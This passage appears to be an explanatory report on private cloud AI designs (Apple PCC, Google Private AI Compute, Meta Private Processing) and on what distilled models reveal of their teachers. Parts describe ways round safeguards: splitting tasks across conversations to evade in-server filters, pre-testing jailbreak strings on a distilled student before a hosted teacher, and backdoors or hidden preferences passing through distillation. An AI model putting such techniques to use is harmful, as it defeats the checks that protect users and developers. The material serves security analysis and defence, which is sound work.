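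The safety case for central hosting is much stronger for models such as Astra and Mythos. OpenAI and Anthropic both make this argument, but they also sell hosted access, and Fortune reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The argument doesn't depend on trusting their motives, though. If a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, a leaked copy would give everyone the abilities that OpenAI now reserves for a few testers. Privacy still matters to users of these models, but zero-retention agreements and more private servers can provide some of it without giving them the weights.

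The choice between shipping and hosting is harder for models of roughly 20 to 140 billion parameters. Nixon and colleagues show that some of them already do useful work on data that can't go to an outside service, and the same competence could help a criminal write software. How much hosting such a model protects the public depends largely on what else people can download. Anyone can download Gemma 4 31B, the model that did best in their tests, so a developer who hosts a similar model to monitor its use can detect only attackers who choose the hosted one.

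## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and other private server designs

A phone can't run the strongest models, and an ordinary hosted service can read whatever its users send. Apple built Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to run its larger models on servers designed so that even its own staff can't read the prompts. The models stay on the servers, so users never hold the weights. Google and Meta have built similar systems.

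The difficulty with all these designs is that the server has to read the prompt to answer it. An encrypted messaging service avoids this because it only passes messages along. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's critique, points out that Apple's servers need unencrypted prompts. Apple therefore lets the server decrypt the prompt and tries to ensure that the server can use it only to produce a reply.

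### How a request travels

The phone first has to decide whether it needs a server at all. According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, software named the System Orchestrator chooses an on-device or server model based on how complex the request is and what personal information it needs. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's original description from June 2024, explains what happens to a request that goes to a server:

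1. The phone puts together the prompt, the choice of model and some settings. It also prepares a little routing information, which leaves out anything that identifies the user or the phone.
2. The request passes through a relay that another company operates, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
3. Apple's load balancer, which shares out work among the servers, offers the phone a small group of servers that are probably free.
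4. The phone checks each server's *attestation*, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed the check can decrypt it.
6. One of them decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

The guarantee depends heavily on step 4. A hash function $H$ turns the server's software $M$ into a short fingerprint $h = H(M)$, and any change to the software changes the fingerprint. The server's hardware signs $h$ together with the server's public encryption key $pk$, which gives a signature $\sigma$. Leaving out some detail, the phone sends its data only if

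$$\text{Verify}(\sigma; h, pk) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad h \in L$$

where $L$ is a public log of the software releases that Apple has approved. Signing the two values together stops an impostor from presenting an honest server's fingerprint with its own encryption key.

Apple also has to know that a request comes from a genuine device without learning which one. It uses RSA blind signatures for this. Suppose Apple's public key is $(n, e)$ and its private key is $d$. The phone picks a random token $t$ and a random number $r$, and asks Apple to sign $t r^e$. Apple returns

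$$(t r^e)^d = t^d r \pmod n$$

The phone divides by $r$ and gets $t^d$, a valid signature on $t$. It can later send the token and signature with a request, and Apple can verify them with its public key. When Apple signed, it saw only $t r^e$, which looks random, so it can't match the token to the phone that asked for the signature. Real versions work the same way but add padding.

Apple has several ways of making deletion reliable. The program that runs the model deletes each request's data when it finishes, and the server regularly replaces the areas of memory that handled user data in case any remains. The server also creates new random storage encryption keys at every restart and never saves them, so nobody can read data stored before the restart.

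### Apple's five requirements

Apple set these requirements for the whole system:

- *Stateless computation*: the server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, even for debugging.
- *Enforceable guarantees*: technical limits enforce the privacy promises, which can't depend on outside components such as the load balancer.
- *No privileged runtime access*: Apple's engineers have no special way into a running server, even during an outage.
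- *Non-targetability*: an attacker can't go after a particular person's data without attacking the system broadly.
- *Verifiable transparency*: researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers users connect to are running it.

The ban on privileged access makes the servers harder to run. Engineers at most cloud companies can log in to a faulty machine to diagnose it, but PCC servers have no remote shell (a program for sending a machine commands from elsewhere) and no general-purpose logging. The only diagnostic data that can leave a server are measurements that Apple specified and reviewed in advance.

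Non-targetability accepts that an attacker may break into a few servers and limits what they gain. Suppose that Apple had 10,000 servers and that each phone encrypted its request to 20 of them. One compromised server could then decrypt at most

$$\frac{20}{10{,}000} = 0.2\%$$

of all requests. Someone who sent 20 requests a day for a year would send 7,300, and the server could decrypt about 15 of them at most. The attacker couldn't choose whose requests to receive and wouldn't know who had written them unless the text gave it away. These numbers are invented, but they show that the design makes spying on a chosen person difficult without making every request safe.

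### What outsiders have checked

Apple promises to publish the software for every production release, along with tools that let researchers run a close copy of a PCC server on a Mac. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* says the company has also published the source code of some important parts, including the program on the user's device that checks attestations and the one that filters a server's logs. The attestation code matters because Apple also writes the phone's software, and a phone that skipped the check would make the rest of the system pointless.

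The phone can confirm that a release is in the log, but not that anyone has examined it. Apple gives itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software. A harmful change could therefore affect users for almost three months before outsiders could study it, although Apple couldn't later remove the log entry without detection. The log would also make it harder for a government to order secret surveillance, because an uncompromised phone would use the altered software only after it appeared in the log.

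In July 2026, the security company Sentry described a serious flaw in the program that prepares a PCC server when it starts. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) says the flaw would let an attacker write files with the highest privileges. The researcher redirected the server's telemetry, including data about its use of AI models, to a machine he controlled. Apple paid him $150,000. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) identifies him as Sentry's founder, Drinor Selmanaj.

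Selmanaj found the flaw in Apple's research environment, not on a server handling customers' requests. His attack also assumed control over the server's configuration, which an ordinary user doesn't have, and he reports capturing telemetry, not prompts. Still, the flaw undermined the promise that only approved data leaves a server. Apple had approved and published the software containing the flaw. Attestation doesn't protect against such flaws because it shows which program is running, but not whether that program has mistakes.

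Apple also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that sets up PCC servers. Such an audit checks whether the controls worked over a period of time. It can find careless handling of servers but is a poor way to find programming errors, so Apple still needs researchers like Selmanaj to look for those.

### Moving a model to Google's data centres

PCC originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple extended it to Google Cloud for AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which handles complex reasoning and tasks that use software tools. According to MacRumors, an Apple vice president described the model's quality as "similar to Gemini frontier models". Apple's own graders were about 10% more satisfied with Cloud Pro's text answers than with those of AFM 3 Cloud, the largest language model that still runs on Apple's chips.

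Apple wanted Nvidia's latest processors, and using them in Google's data centers meant trusting more companies. Google's employees can physically reach the servers, and Google's software runs underneath Apple's. A cloud customer normally rents a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. The software that manages the virtual machine can read its memory. *Confidential computing* is meant to prevent this by putting the virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment.

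PCC has to protect a prompt along its whole path. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) explain in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Intel's TDX isolates the virtual machine on the main processor, and that Nvidia's equivalent does the same on its Blackwell graphics chips. Google's Titan chip checks that each machine has started correctly. Apple and Google also wrote open-source software for the layer beneath the virtual machine, so researchers can inspect that layer too.

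If these protections work, Google can switch the servers off but can't read what they are processing. Apple still decides which software the servers run, and iPhones won't use servers running software that Apple hasn't approved.

There is good reason to doubt that the chips alone are enough. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that observes data moving between a server's processor and its memory. It requires physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. The researchers recovered secret keys used for attestation from machines protected by Intel's TDX and attacked AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. They also showed that the attack could undermine Nvidia's protection for graphics chips. Intel and AMD generally don't promise that their technology will stop physical attacks of this kind.

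Someone who steals an attestation key can sign any fingerprint, including that of approved software running on an unprotected machine. The machine doesn't have to be in a data centre. Flashbots, a blockchain research organization, notes that attestation alone doesn't show who owns a machine. It describes a public registry that Google set up so people can check whether a host belongs to Google.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes similar precautions for PCC. Apple keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak user data if compromised, it requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers, so stealing one company's key shouldn't be enough. Apple also says that it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone and that it must verify Google's firmware and host software too.

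These measures address the right weaknesses, but the Google version has a much shorter track record. When Apple announced the new architecture, it said that outside experts could verify its privacy guarantees "at any time", according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models*. But Apple's security team wrote that PCC on Google Cloud would add protections gradually during a summer preview, and promised an updated security guide and details of the research programme later in the year. Early testers therefore had to trust Apple and Google more than the full design requires.

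### Prompts and weights need different protection

Apple's security documents are mainly about users' data, but many of the same measures protect the weights. It is hard to copy a file of many gigabytes from a server that has no remote access and sends out little except answers and a few approved measurements. Most users have no physical access to the server. An attacker has to find a remotely exploitable flaw, get into a data centre, tamper with hardware before delivery, or steal the model from wherever Apple trains and stores it. PCC does not prevent theft from the training systems.

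Spreading requests across many servers protects prompts much better than weights. An attacker who breaks into one server can read only a small share of people's requests, and each prompt soon disappears. But a server that runs a model on its own has to hold all of the model's weights, which stay the same until Apple updates the model, so the same break-in could expose the whole model. Even if Apple splits Cloud Pro across several machines, an attacker needs to break into only one group of machines that together hold all the weights.

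Google has the best physical access to Cloud Pro's servers, but it probably has little reason to steal the model because it helped Apple build the model family and has its own frontier models. Another developer renting servers from a direct competitor might worry more about theft, and cloud companies now advertise protection against it. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google and AMD promise to shield both prompts and model weights on the TPU 8tx, a new version of Google's AI processor. It also notes that key security details remain unpublished, so outsiders can't yet judge the claim.

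### Google's and Meta's versions

Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for features that need more computing power than a phone has. Google's *Private AI Compute technical brief* describes a chain of trust. The phone opens an encrypted connection to a front-end server protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. That server makes encrypted connections to the other services and to the machines with Google's TPUs, which join the system only after passing attestation. The phone relies on the front end to check the machines that run the model.

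This makes the connection between the front end and the model servers especially important. NCC Group (2025), a security company that reviewed Private AI Compute for Google, examined, among other things, what happens to private data after a crash and which connections can carry data out. But it reported that it could not fully cover several components, including attestation and encryption between the front end and the model servers. The review is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle whether that connection is secure.

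Google has since published the results of another independent audit, along with an updated brief and a tamper-proof record of its server software, according to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026). Google also plans to let the system remember things between sessions. It would encrypt each user's data, keep the keys only on that user's devices, and briefly decrypt the data inside a protected server when the model needs it. This would make an assistant more useful, but stored conversations are more attractive to attackers than ones deleted after each reply. The privacy of months of data would also depend on how well people protect their phones.

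Meta introduced Private Processing in 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. WhatsApp encrypts messages between users' devices, so sending them to an ordinary Meta server would have broken its main privacy promise. Like Apple's design, Meta's uses anonymous credentials, a relay operated by another company, attestation, and a public record of the software. It runs on AMD and Nvidia hardware in servers that Meta controls.

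| System | Main hardware | Who operates the servers | User data after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCC on Apple silicon | Apple chips | Apple | Deleted |
| PCC on Google Cloud | Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips | Google, running software Apple approves | Deleted |
| Google Private AI Compute | AMD processors and Google TPUs | Google | Deleted so far; Google plans encrypted memory |
| Meta Private Processing | AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips | Meta | Deleted |

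In all four cases, the weights stay with the model's developer or its cloud supplier. Apple's and Google's own hardware leaves fewer outside companies to trust, but the company making the privacy promise then designs much of the equipment that enforces it. PCC on Google Cloud is the only system in the table where one company approves the software and another controls the building. Apple and Google would have to cooperate to bypass some of its protections, although a mistake by either could still weaken the system.

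### Daily limits and fees

Private servers need an internet connection, and someone has to pay for them. Apple had already announced daily limits on its server features, and in November 2026 it linked them to iCloud+, its paid storage plans. IBTimes UK's *Apple Caps 'Complex Requests' on Siri AI in iOS 27.3* reports that people on the free and 50 GB plans get a standard allowance for each device, while larger plans raise it. Basic commands such as setting a timer don't count toward the allowance. Apple hasn't published how many requests the standard allowance includes.

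NDTV Profit's *From 320 To 20* reports that an analysis of test software found that the limit had dropped from 320 requests per device to 20. Apple hasn't confirmed either figure and could change the limits before release. Appleosophy's *Apple further details Siri AI usage limits via iCloud+* (2026) gives the US prices and Apple's official multiples.

| iCloud+ plan | Price per month | Apple's maximum allowance | Reported extra requests per day |
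|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GB | $0.99 | Standard | None |
| 200 GB | $2.99 | 2 times standard | 20 |
| 2 TB | $9.99 | 5 times standard | 80 |
| 6 TB | $29.99 | 10 times standard | 180 |
| 12 TB | $59.99 | 20 times standard | 380 |

The reported numbers match the official multiples exactly for someone with one device. For example, 20 standard requests plus 80 extra make 100, or five times the standard allowance. Families share the extra requests, so each person may get far fewer.

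Someone who used all 80 extra requests on the 2 TB plan every day for 30 days would pay about 0.4 cents per request, even with none of the price attributed to storage. At the earlier assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, that would pay for about 42,000 tokens. A short rewrite needs far fewer, but a task that searches through emails and uses several apps might need that many. The plans don't reveal Apple's costs, but they show that it expects heavy users to pay.

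### Detecting misuse without reading prompts

PCC keeps some of the safety advantages of ordinary hosting, since Apple can still update or withdraw the model and users can't fine-tune it. But Apple gives up the records hosts use to notice and investigate patterns. A host that doesn't keep requests and can't identify who sent them couldn't have connected the many small tasks in GTG-1002's espionage campaign.

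Cloud Pro's design makes this a practical concern. Apple offers the model in Shortcuts, its automation app, and lists other developers' apps among the features that use PCC. People can therefore write their own prompts for the model instead of using only fixed functions such as proofreading. The model is also intended for multi-step work with software tools, the kind of work GTG-1002 gave Claude.

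Automatic filters can still run inside the protected server. The server has already decrypted the prompt, so a classifier can read it and refuse the request or stop a task partway through. Apple says it uses guardrail models for different languages, but doesn't say how much of the checking happens on its servers. If a filter blocks a harmless request, the user doesn't get an answer, but the mistake doesn't expose their private conversation to an employee. However, the developer can't examine the mistake and may not learn that the filter keeps blocking harmless questions.

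A filter can also check a whole conversation if the phone sends the earlier messages along with the new one. An attacker can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each small task. With Google's planned memory, a classifier inside the server could look for patterns in a user's stored history while the model was using it. Google hasn't said it will do this, and an attacker could erase the history or use another account.

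Usage limits provide some protection without anyone reading prompts. A blind signature hides which phone a token came from, but the company can still limit how many tokens each phone gets per day. Apple doesn't say whether it enforces its limits this way. If the reported figures are right, someone with one device would get at most 400 requests a day, even on the largest plan. At three requests a second, those would run out in a little over two minutes, so an attack like GTG-1002's would need many devices or accounts, which costs money and takes time. Limits do much less against someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

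The host can also collect totals. Apple could approve a counter that reports how often its filters block requests, and a sudden rise might mean that a new jailbreak is spreading. Google's brief links to its research on confidential federated analytics, a way of computing statistics from many people's data without showing analysts the individual records. A developer can learn from totals that a filter needs improving, but not who the attacker is or which victims to warn.

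Banning people is harder but probably possible. Apple's usage terms cover unreasonable use and enforcement, but Apple can't base a ban on prompts it never sees. Cryptographers have designed anonymous credentials that let a service block someone for past behaviour without learning who they are. A protected server could use these credentials to refuse a device after several serious warnings. An innocent person would have difficulty appealing, though, because the server would have deleted the conversations that caused the warnings.

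A developer could also program its servers to send the most alarming prompts to human reviewers. Attestation would make this hard to hide, since the software would be in the public log. But the developer would have to give up the promise that nobody else can read a prompt. Because serious misuse is so rare, even an accurate classifier would send reviewers mostly innocent conversations. Users can volunteer data instead. MacRumors describes a setting in test software for Apple TV that would let Apple collect people's conversations with Siri to improve its models. Such data helps with ordinary mistakes, but an attacker would leave the setting off.

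Filters are also hard to open to public inspection. Researchers can verify that a server runs a particular classifier, but they can't thoroughly study what it blocks without its weights. Publishing those weights would let attackers test prompts against the filter in private, as Guyomard and colleagues did with SafetyCore's image classifier, so keeping them secret makes sense for safety. Apple's list of what it publishes covers the operating system, applications and other executable programs, and doesn't mention model weights.

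Filters inside the server may be enough for a phone assistant with modest abilities and a low daily limit, but they are a weak substitute for monitoring when the model has GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. A developer could still check who its customers are while private servers hide what they write. A hospital or power company could prove its identity, sign a contract, and use a powerful model without showing its prompts to the developer. If someone stole that customer's login, the developer would see requests from a trusted customer and would have no text to examine after an attack.

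## Whether small distilled models reveal their teachers

Keeping a large model on a server protects its weights, but developers also use large models to train the small ones they ship on phones. According to MacRumors, Apple's AI vice president, Amar Subramanya, told reporters in June 2026 that Apple had refined four of its five new models "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". The four include both on-device models, so anyone who extracts AFM 3 Core gets a model trained partly on the outputs of Google's Gemini.

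How much that matters to Google depends on what a small model gets from a large one. The small model might contain some of the large model's weights, or just have some of its abilities. It might also share weaknesses that an attacker could look for in private, or carry over private training data and hidden behaviors that nobody meant to pass on.

### How distillation works

*Distillation* means training a smaller model, the *student*, on the outputs of a larger one, the *teacher*. In the simplest method, the developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves its text answers, and fine-tunes the student to reproduce them. Any customer of a hosted model can do this, though the host's terms may forbid it.

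A developer with fuller access can also use the teacher's probabilities. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, use a version with a *temperature*, $T$. If $v_i$ is the teacher's score for token $i$, the probability of that token is

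$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

Suppose the teacher gives three tokens scores of 4, 2 and 0. At $T=1$ their probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At $T=2$ they are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order stays the same, but the less likely tokens get a larger share of the probability.

The probabilities of those less likely tokens contain a lot of information. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a good image classifier, which will hardly ever mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but will do so far more often than it mistakes one for a carrot. A student that learns from the teacher's probabilities sees how all three tokens in the example above compare every time, while one that learns only from the teacher's text would see the third token about once in 63 samples.

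Let $q_i(T)$ be the student's probabilities, $y$ the correct answer, and $\lambda$ a number between 0 and 1. The student's training then tries to minimize the loss

$$L = -\lambda T^2 \sum_i p_i(T)\log q_i(T) \;-\; (1-\lambda)\log q_y(1)$$

The first part is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, and the second is smallest when the student is certain of the correct answer. Raising the temperature shrinks the first part's effect on the student's weights by roughly $1/T^2$, so the factor $T^2$ restores the balance between the two parts. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when the second part counted for much less than the first. If the developer has only the teacher's text, only the second part of the loss remains, with the teacher's token treated as the correct answer.

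### The teacher's weights

Neither method copies the teacher's weights. The student has its own weights, which training adjusts to make its outputs more like the teacher's. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, distilled its reasoning model R1 this way in January 2025. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), it made students with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. The Qwen students trained on about 800,000 samples that DeepSeek curated using R1. Someone who downloads a Qwen student gets an altered version of Alibaba's weights and none of R1's.

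A phone-sized student couldn't store much of a large teacher. AFM 3 Core would take up about 0.75 GB if Apple still uses 2 bits per weight. Google doesn't publish Gemini's size, but a teacher with 400 billion parameters at 16 bits each would take up 800 GB, and the student would have room for less than 0.1% of that even if it stored nothing else.

Some other ways of making a small model do reuse the large model's weights. *Collaborative Learning of On-Device Small Model and Cloud-Based Large Model* (2025) lists pruning, which removes part of a large model, and quantization. If a developer prunes its server model and ships the result, a leak exposes some of the server model's weights, perhaps in slightly changed form. "A smaller version of our server model" can therefore mean either a distilled model or a pruned one, and the risks of shipping them are very different.

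### How much ability passes over

Distillation worked well in its early tests. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network to recognize handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. When they also trained the small network to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74, so distillation removed 72 of the 79 extra errors.

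Reading digits is a narrow task, and early attempts to copy a general chatbot went much worse. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers to 255 prompts as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

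But the students had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model did the same 13% of the time and the student 81%. Training the 13-billion-parameter model on ChatGPT's general conversations lowered its score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, from 20 to 15, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. Training it on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test raised its score to 27. The researchers found it fairly easy to copy one skill, but thought that copying ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous and much more varied set of answers. Starting from a better base model helped more than adding general conversations.

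The R1 students look far more successful, at least in mathematics. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics exam, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without R1 as a teacher, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and it scored 47.0%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%, which closes about 78% of the gap between the model trained without a teacher and R1.

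*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) tested the Qwen students alongside other Qwen models fine-tuned on s1K, a much smaller set of curated worked solutions. MATH contains competition problems, and GPQA contains hard science questions on which random guessing scores about 25%.

| Student size | MATH, R1's large set | MATH, small set | GPQA, R1's large set | GPQA, small set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
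| 1.5 billion | 81.8% | 42.6% | 40.4% | 17.7% |
| 7 billion | 88.2% | 74.0% | 51.5% | 16.7% |
| 14 billion | 90.4% | 79.4% | 55.8% | 41.4% |
| 32 billion | 91.4% | 87.0% | 59.6% | 60.1% |

The comparison is imperfect because the two groups may have started from different versions of Qwen. Still, the small students seem to need many examples, while the largest does nearly as well with a few. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' view that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a base model already knows. DeepSeek also had better base models than Gudibande's group had in 2023, and its samples contained R1's written reasoning, which shows a student how to reach an answer.

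A phone-sized model can therefore learn a surprising amount of a large teacher's skill at one kind of problem. It probably picks up much less of the teacher's factual knowledge, since it has far fewer parameters to store it. How dangerous a leaked student would be depends more on which of the teacher's answers the developer used, and on what the student had already learned, than on the size of either model.

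### Leaving an ability behind

A developer might want a student to learn most of what its teacher can do, but not, for example, how to help make a weapon. *Unlearning* methods try to remove an ability from a model that already has it. Most only suppress the ability, and a little fine-tuning brings it back, so they are weak protection for weights that may leak.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that distilling a model after unlearning makes the removed ability much harder to restore. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean standing in for a dangerous ability. They suppressed its Korean with one of three unlearning methods, then trained a new model from random weights to match the suppressed model's output probabilities. They fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500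 steps at several learning rates and, for each model, counted the attempt that recovered the most Korean.

The suppressed model relearned Korean quickly, but the student took much longer, in some cases nearly as long as a model that had never been trained on Korean. The researchers got broadly similar results when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

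The random starting weights caused the difference. In another test, the researchers trained the original bilingual model until its outputs nearly matched those of an English-only model, but it still relearned Korean quickly. Its old weights evidently kept something useful for Korean that its answers no longer showed, so a developer can't confirm that an ability is gone just by asking the model questions.

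Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). More damage made the ability harder to recover but the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the method protected as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% of the computing.

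The method did less well on a real product, Google's open model Gemma-2-2B, which the researchers tested for knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. It slowed relearning but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 4.88% on average. Some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers think they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much data as Gemma's original training.

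The method doesn't prevent relearning. Anyone with the student's weights and enough Korean text can teach it Korean, so the method helps most when good training material for the dangerous ability is hard to find. It also wouldn't work for students like DeepSeek's, which start from an existing model and keep whatever abilities that model had.

A student can learn a dangerous subject from a teacher that hasn't unlearned it, even if the subject is left out of the distillation examples. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the examples they used to distil a digit classifier. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for other digits, because the teacher gave "3" a higher probability when a 2 or an 8 resembled one. A developer that distils on probabilities should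 therefore suppress the ability in the teacher first.

### Attacks found on the student

The researchers who fooled Google's SafetyCore classifier developed their altered images on an extracted copy with the same weights as the original. A student's weights differ from its teacher's, so an attack developed on the student works on the teacher only if both models make the same mistakes.

An attack developed on a distilled model may also work on its teacher. Gudibande and colleagues found that students of ChatGPT also learned to refuse questionable requests, so a student may refuse roughly the same requests as its teacher. In 2023 Zou and colleagues, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for nonsense strings that stopped open models from refusing. Many strings tuned on Vicuna, an open model fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations, also worked on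 ChatGPT, but they worked much less often on Anthropic's Claude. Zou and colleagues suggested that Vicuna's training might explain the difference, but Claude may also have had better defences.

Testing prompts on the student first could help an attacker even if few of those that work there also work on the teacher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 candidate prompts gets past the teacher's refusals, but one in 100 of those that work on the student does. This filtering cuts the average number of attempts on the hosted model from 10,000 to 100, which gives the host far fewer chances to notice and ban the account. However, a hosted model usually has classifiers around it that the student can't imitate.

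Attackers can already practise on open-weight models, so a leaked student helps them only if it predicts the teacher's mistakes better than those models do. A fair test would compare the student with an unrelated open model of similar quality, using the same attack on the same teacher. Results from Vicuna and its teacher, ChatGPT, suggest that distillation does help the attacker, but this is one pair of old models.

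### Hidden habits

A student can also pick up things that appear nowhere in its training text. Cloud and colleagues described this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
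3. Fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without mentioning cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often answers "cat" far more than before. In most of these experiments, the teacher and the student are copies of the same model, and Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by this shared starting point. A simplified version of their argument goes as follows. Suppose a little training changes the teacher's weights by $\Delta$. Its outputs for a prompt $x$ then change by about $J(x)\Delta$, where the matrix $J(x)$ describes how each output responds to each weight. If the student starts from the same weights and takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its weights change by

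$$\delta = \eta\,J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\lVert J(x)\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about, so training on number lists can also shift the weights that affect which animals the student prefers. This guarantee no longer holds if the student has different starting weights, because its $J$ is then different.

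In most experiments, the effect is much weaker when the teacher and student are built on different models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model wrote a million number lists to train students. A student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers after training. A Llama student named cats in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals between Qwen and OLMo, another open model, and found no transfer in either direction. For example, Qwen named cats in 2.0% of answers before training on OLMo's numbers and 1.2% after.

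In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) looked harder for small effects by running thousands of experiments on small models, mostly with 160 million parameters. They counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student. This happened in 97% of runs when student and teacher were the same model, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points. When their architectures differed, it happened in 14% of runs, with a typical increase of 2.5 points in those runs. The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but it is much rarer and smaller.

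Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA. It also depended on the instructions placed before the conversation. One student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. Afterward, it did so in 50.4% when the instructions matched its training and in 12.9% when there were no instructions. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when they fine-tuned all the weights, although in a much smaller model. The effect therefore seems to be more than an artifact of LoRA, but it does look fragile.

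Skills can transfer this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters in words answered unrelated questions, and a student built on the same model trained on the answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose by 16.8 percentage points, and by 32.5 in a different set-up. A student from another model family gained nothing. *Beyond Owls* also reports that backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, can transfer. A developer that distils a model into another copy of the same model therefore can't rely on removing suspicious text from the training data to prevent such transfer.

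Most of the reassuring results for teachers and students that are different models come from experiments with number lists, but real distillation mostly uses ordinary language. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work from 2026 in which hidden preferences passed between model families through filtered prose. Distilling on the teacher's probabilities may also transfer preferences more strongly, since Tang and colleagues found that it passed them on more consistently and with less training.

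### Memorized text

A student model could expose private information from its teacher's training data. Large models can memorize passages they were trained on, including people's contact details, and a student could learn those passages if the teacher repeated them in its answers. If one in 100,000 of the teacher's answers contained such a passage, a set of 800,000 answers would include about eight. A small student might not memorize a passage that appeared only once, but it would be more likely to if all eight answers contained the same one.

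The digit experiment shows that a student can learn a general idea, such as the shape of a 3, from the teacher's probabilities without seeing an example. A phone number has no such pattern to infer, so the student would probably have to see it or something very close to it. Developers can search the teacher's text for sensitive details before training the student on it. Probabilities are much harder to search because they contain information about answers the teacher never wrote.

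### What AFM 3 Core could reveal about Gemini

Apple has said little about how it used Gemini. Its description of the models mentions a collaboration with Google and "synthetic data", but not Gemini by name. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini*, citing The Information, reports that Google gave Apple "complete access" to Gemini, and that Apple could ask it to perform tasks and explain its reasoning, then train smaller models on the results. Written reasoning is an output, and a smaller model can learn to produce it through quite different internal computations, so the article goes too far when it says the smaller models learn Gemini's.

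Someone who extracted AFM 3 Core would almost certainly not get a usable part of Gemini's weights. They would get some of Gemini's ability at the tasks Apple chose, and perhaps traces of its style and refusals. They would have trouble telling which parts came from Gemini, because Apple also used its own data, reinforcement learning and heavy compression. Anyone who wants to know how Gemini answers questions can ask it directly and get better answers than a 3-billion-parameter student's.

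AFM 3 Core might help someone look for attacks on Gemini, but Google already publishes models that are probably at least as closely related to Gemini. Gemma's capabilities are often distilled from Gemini, according to a summary of a talk by Google DeepMind's Farabet in *Google Gemma and Open Source AI Models*. An attacker can download Gemma 4 legally, without breaking into a phone. A leaked AFM 3 Core therefore seems to add little risk for Google.

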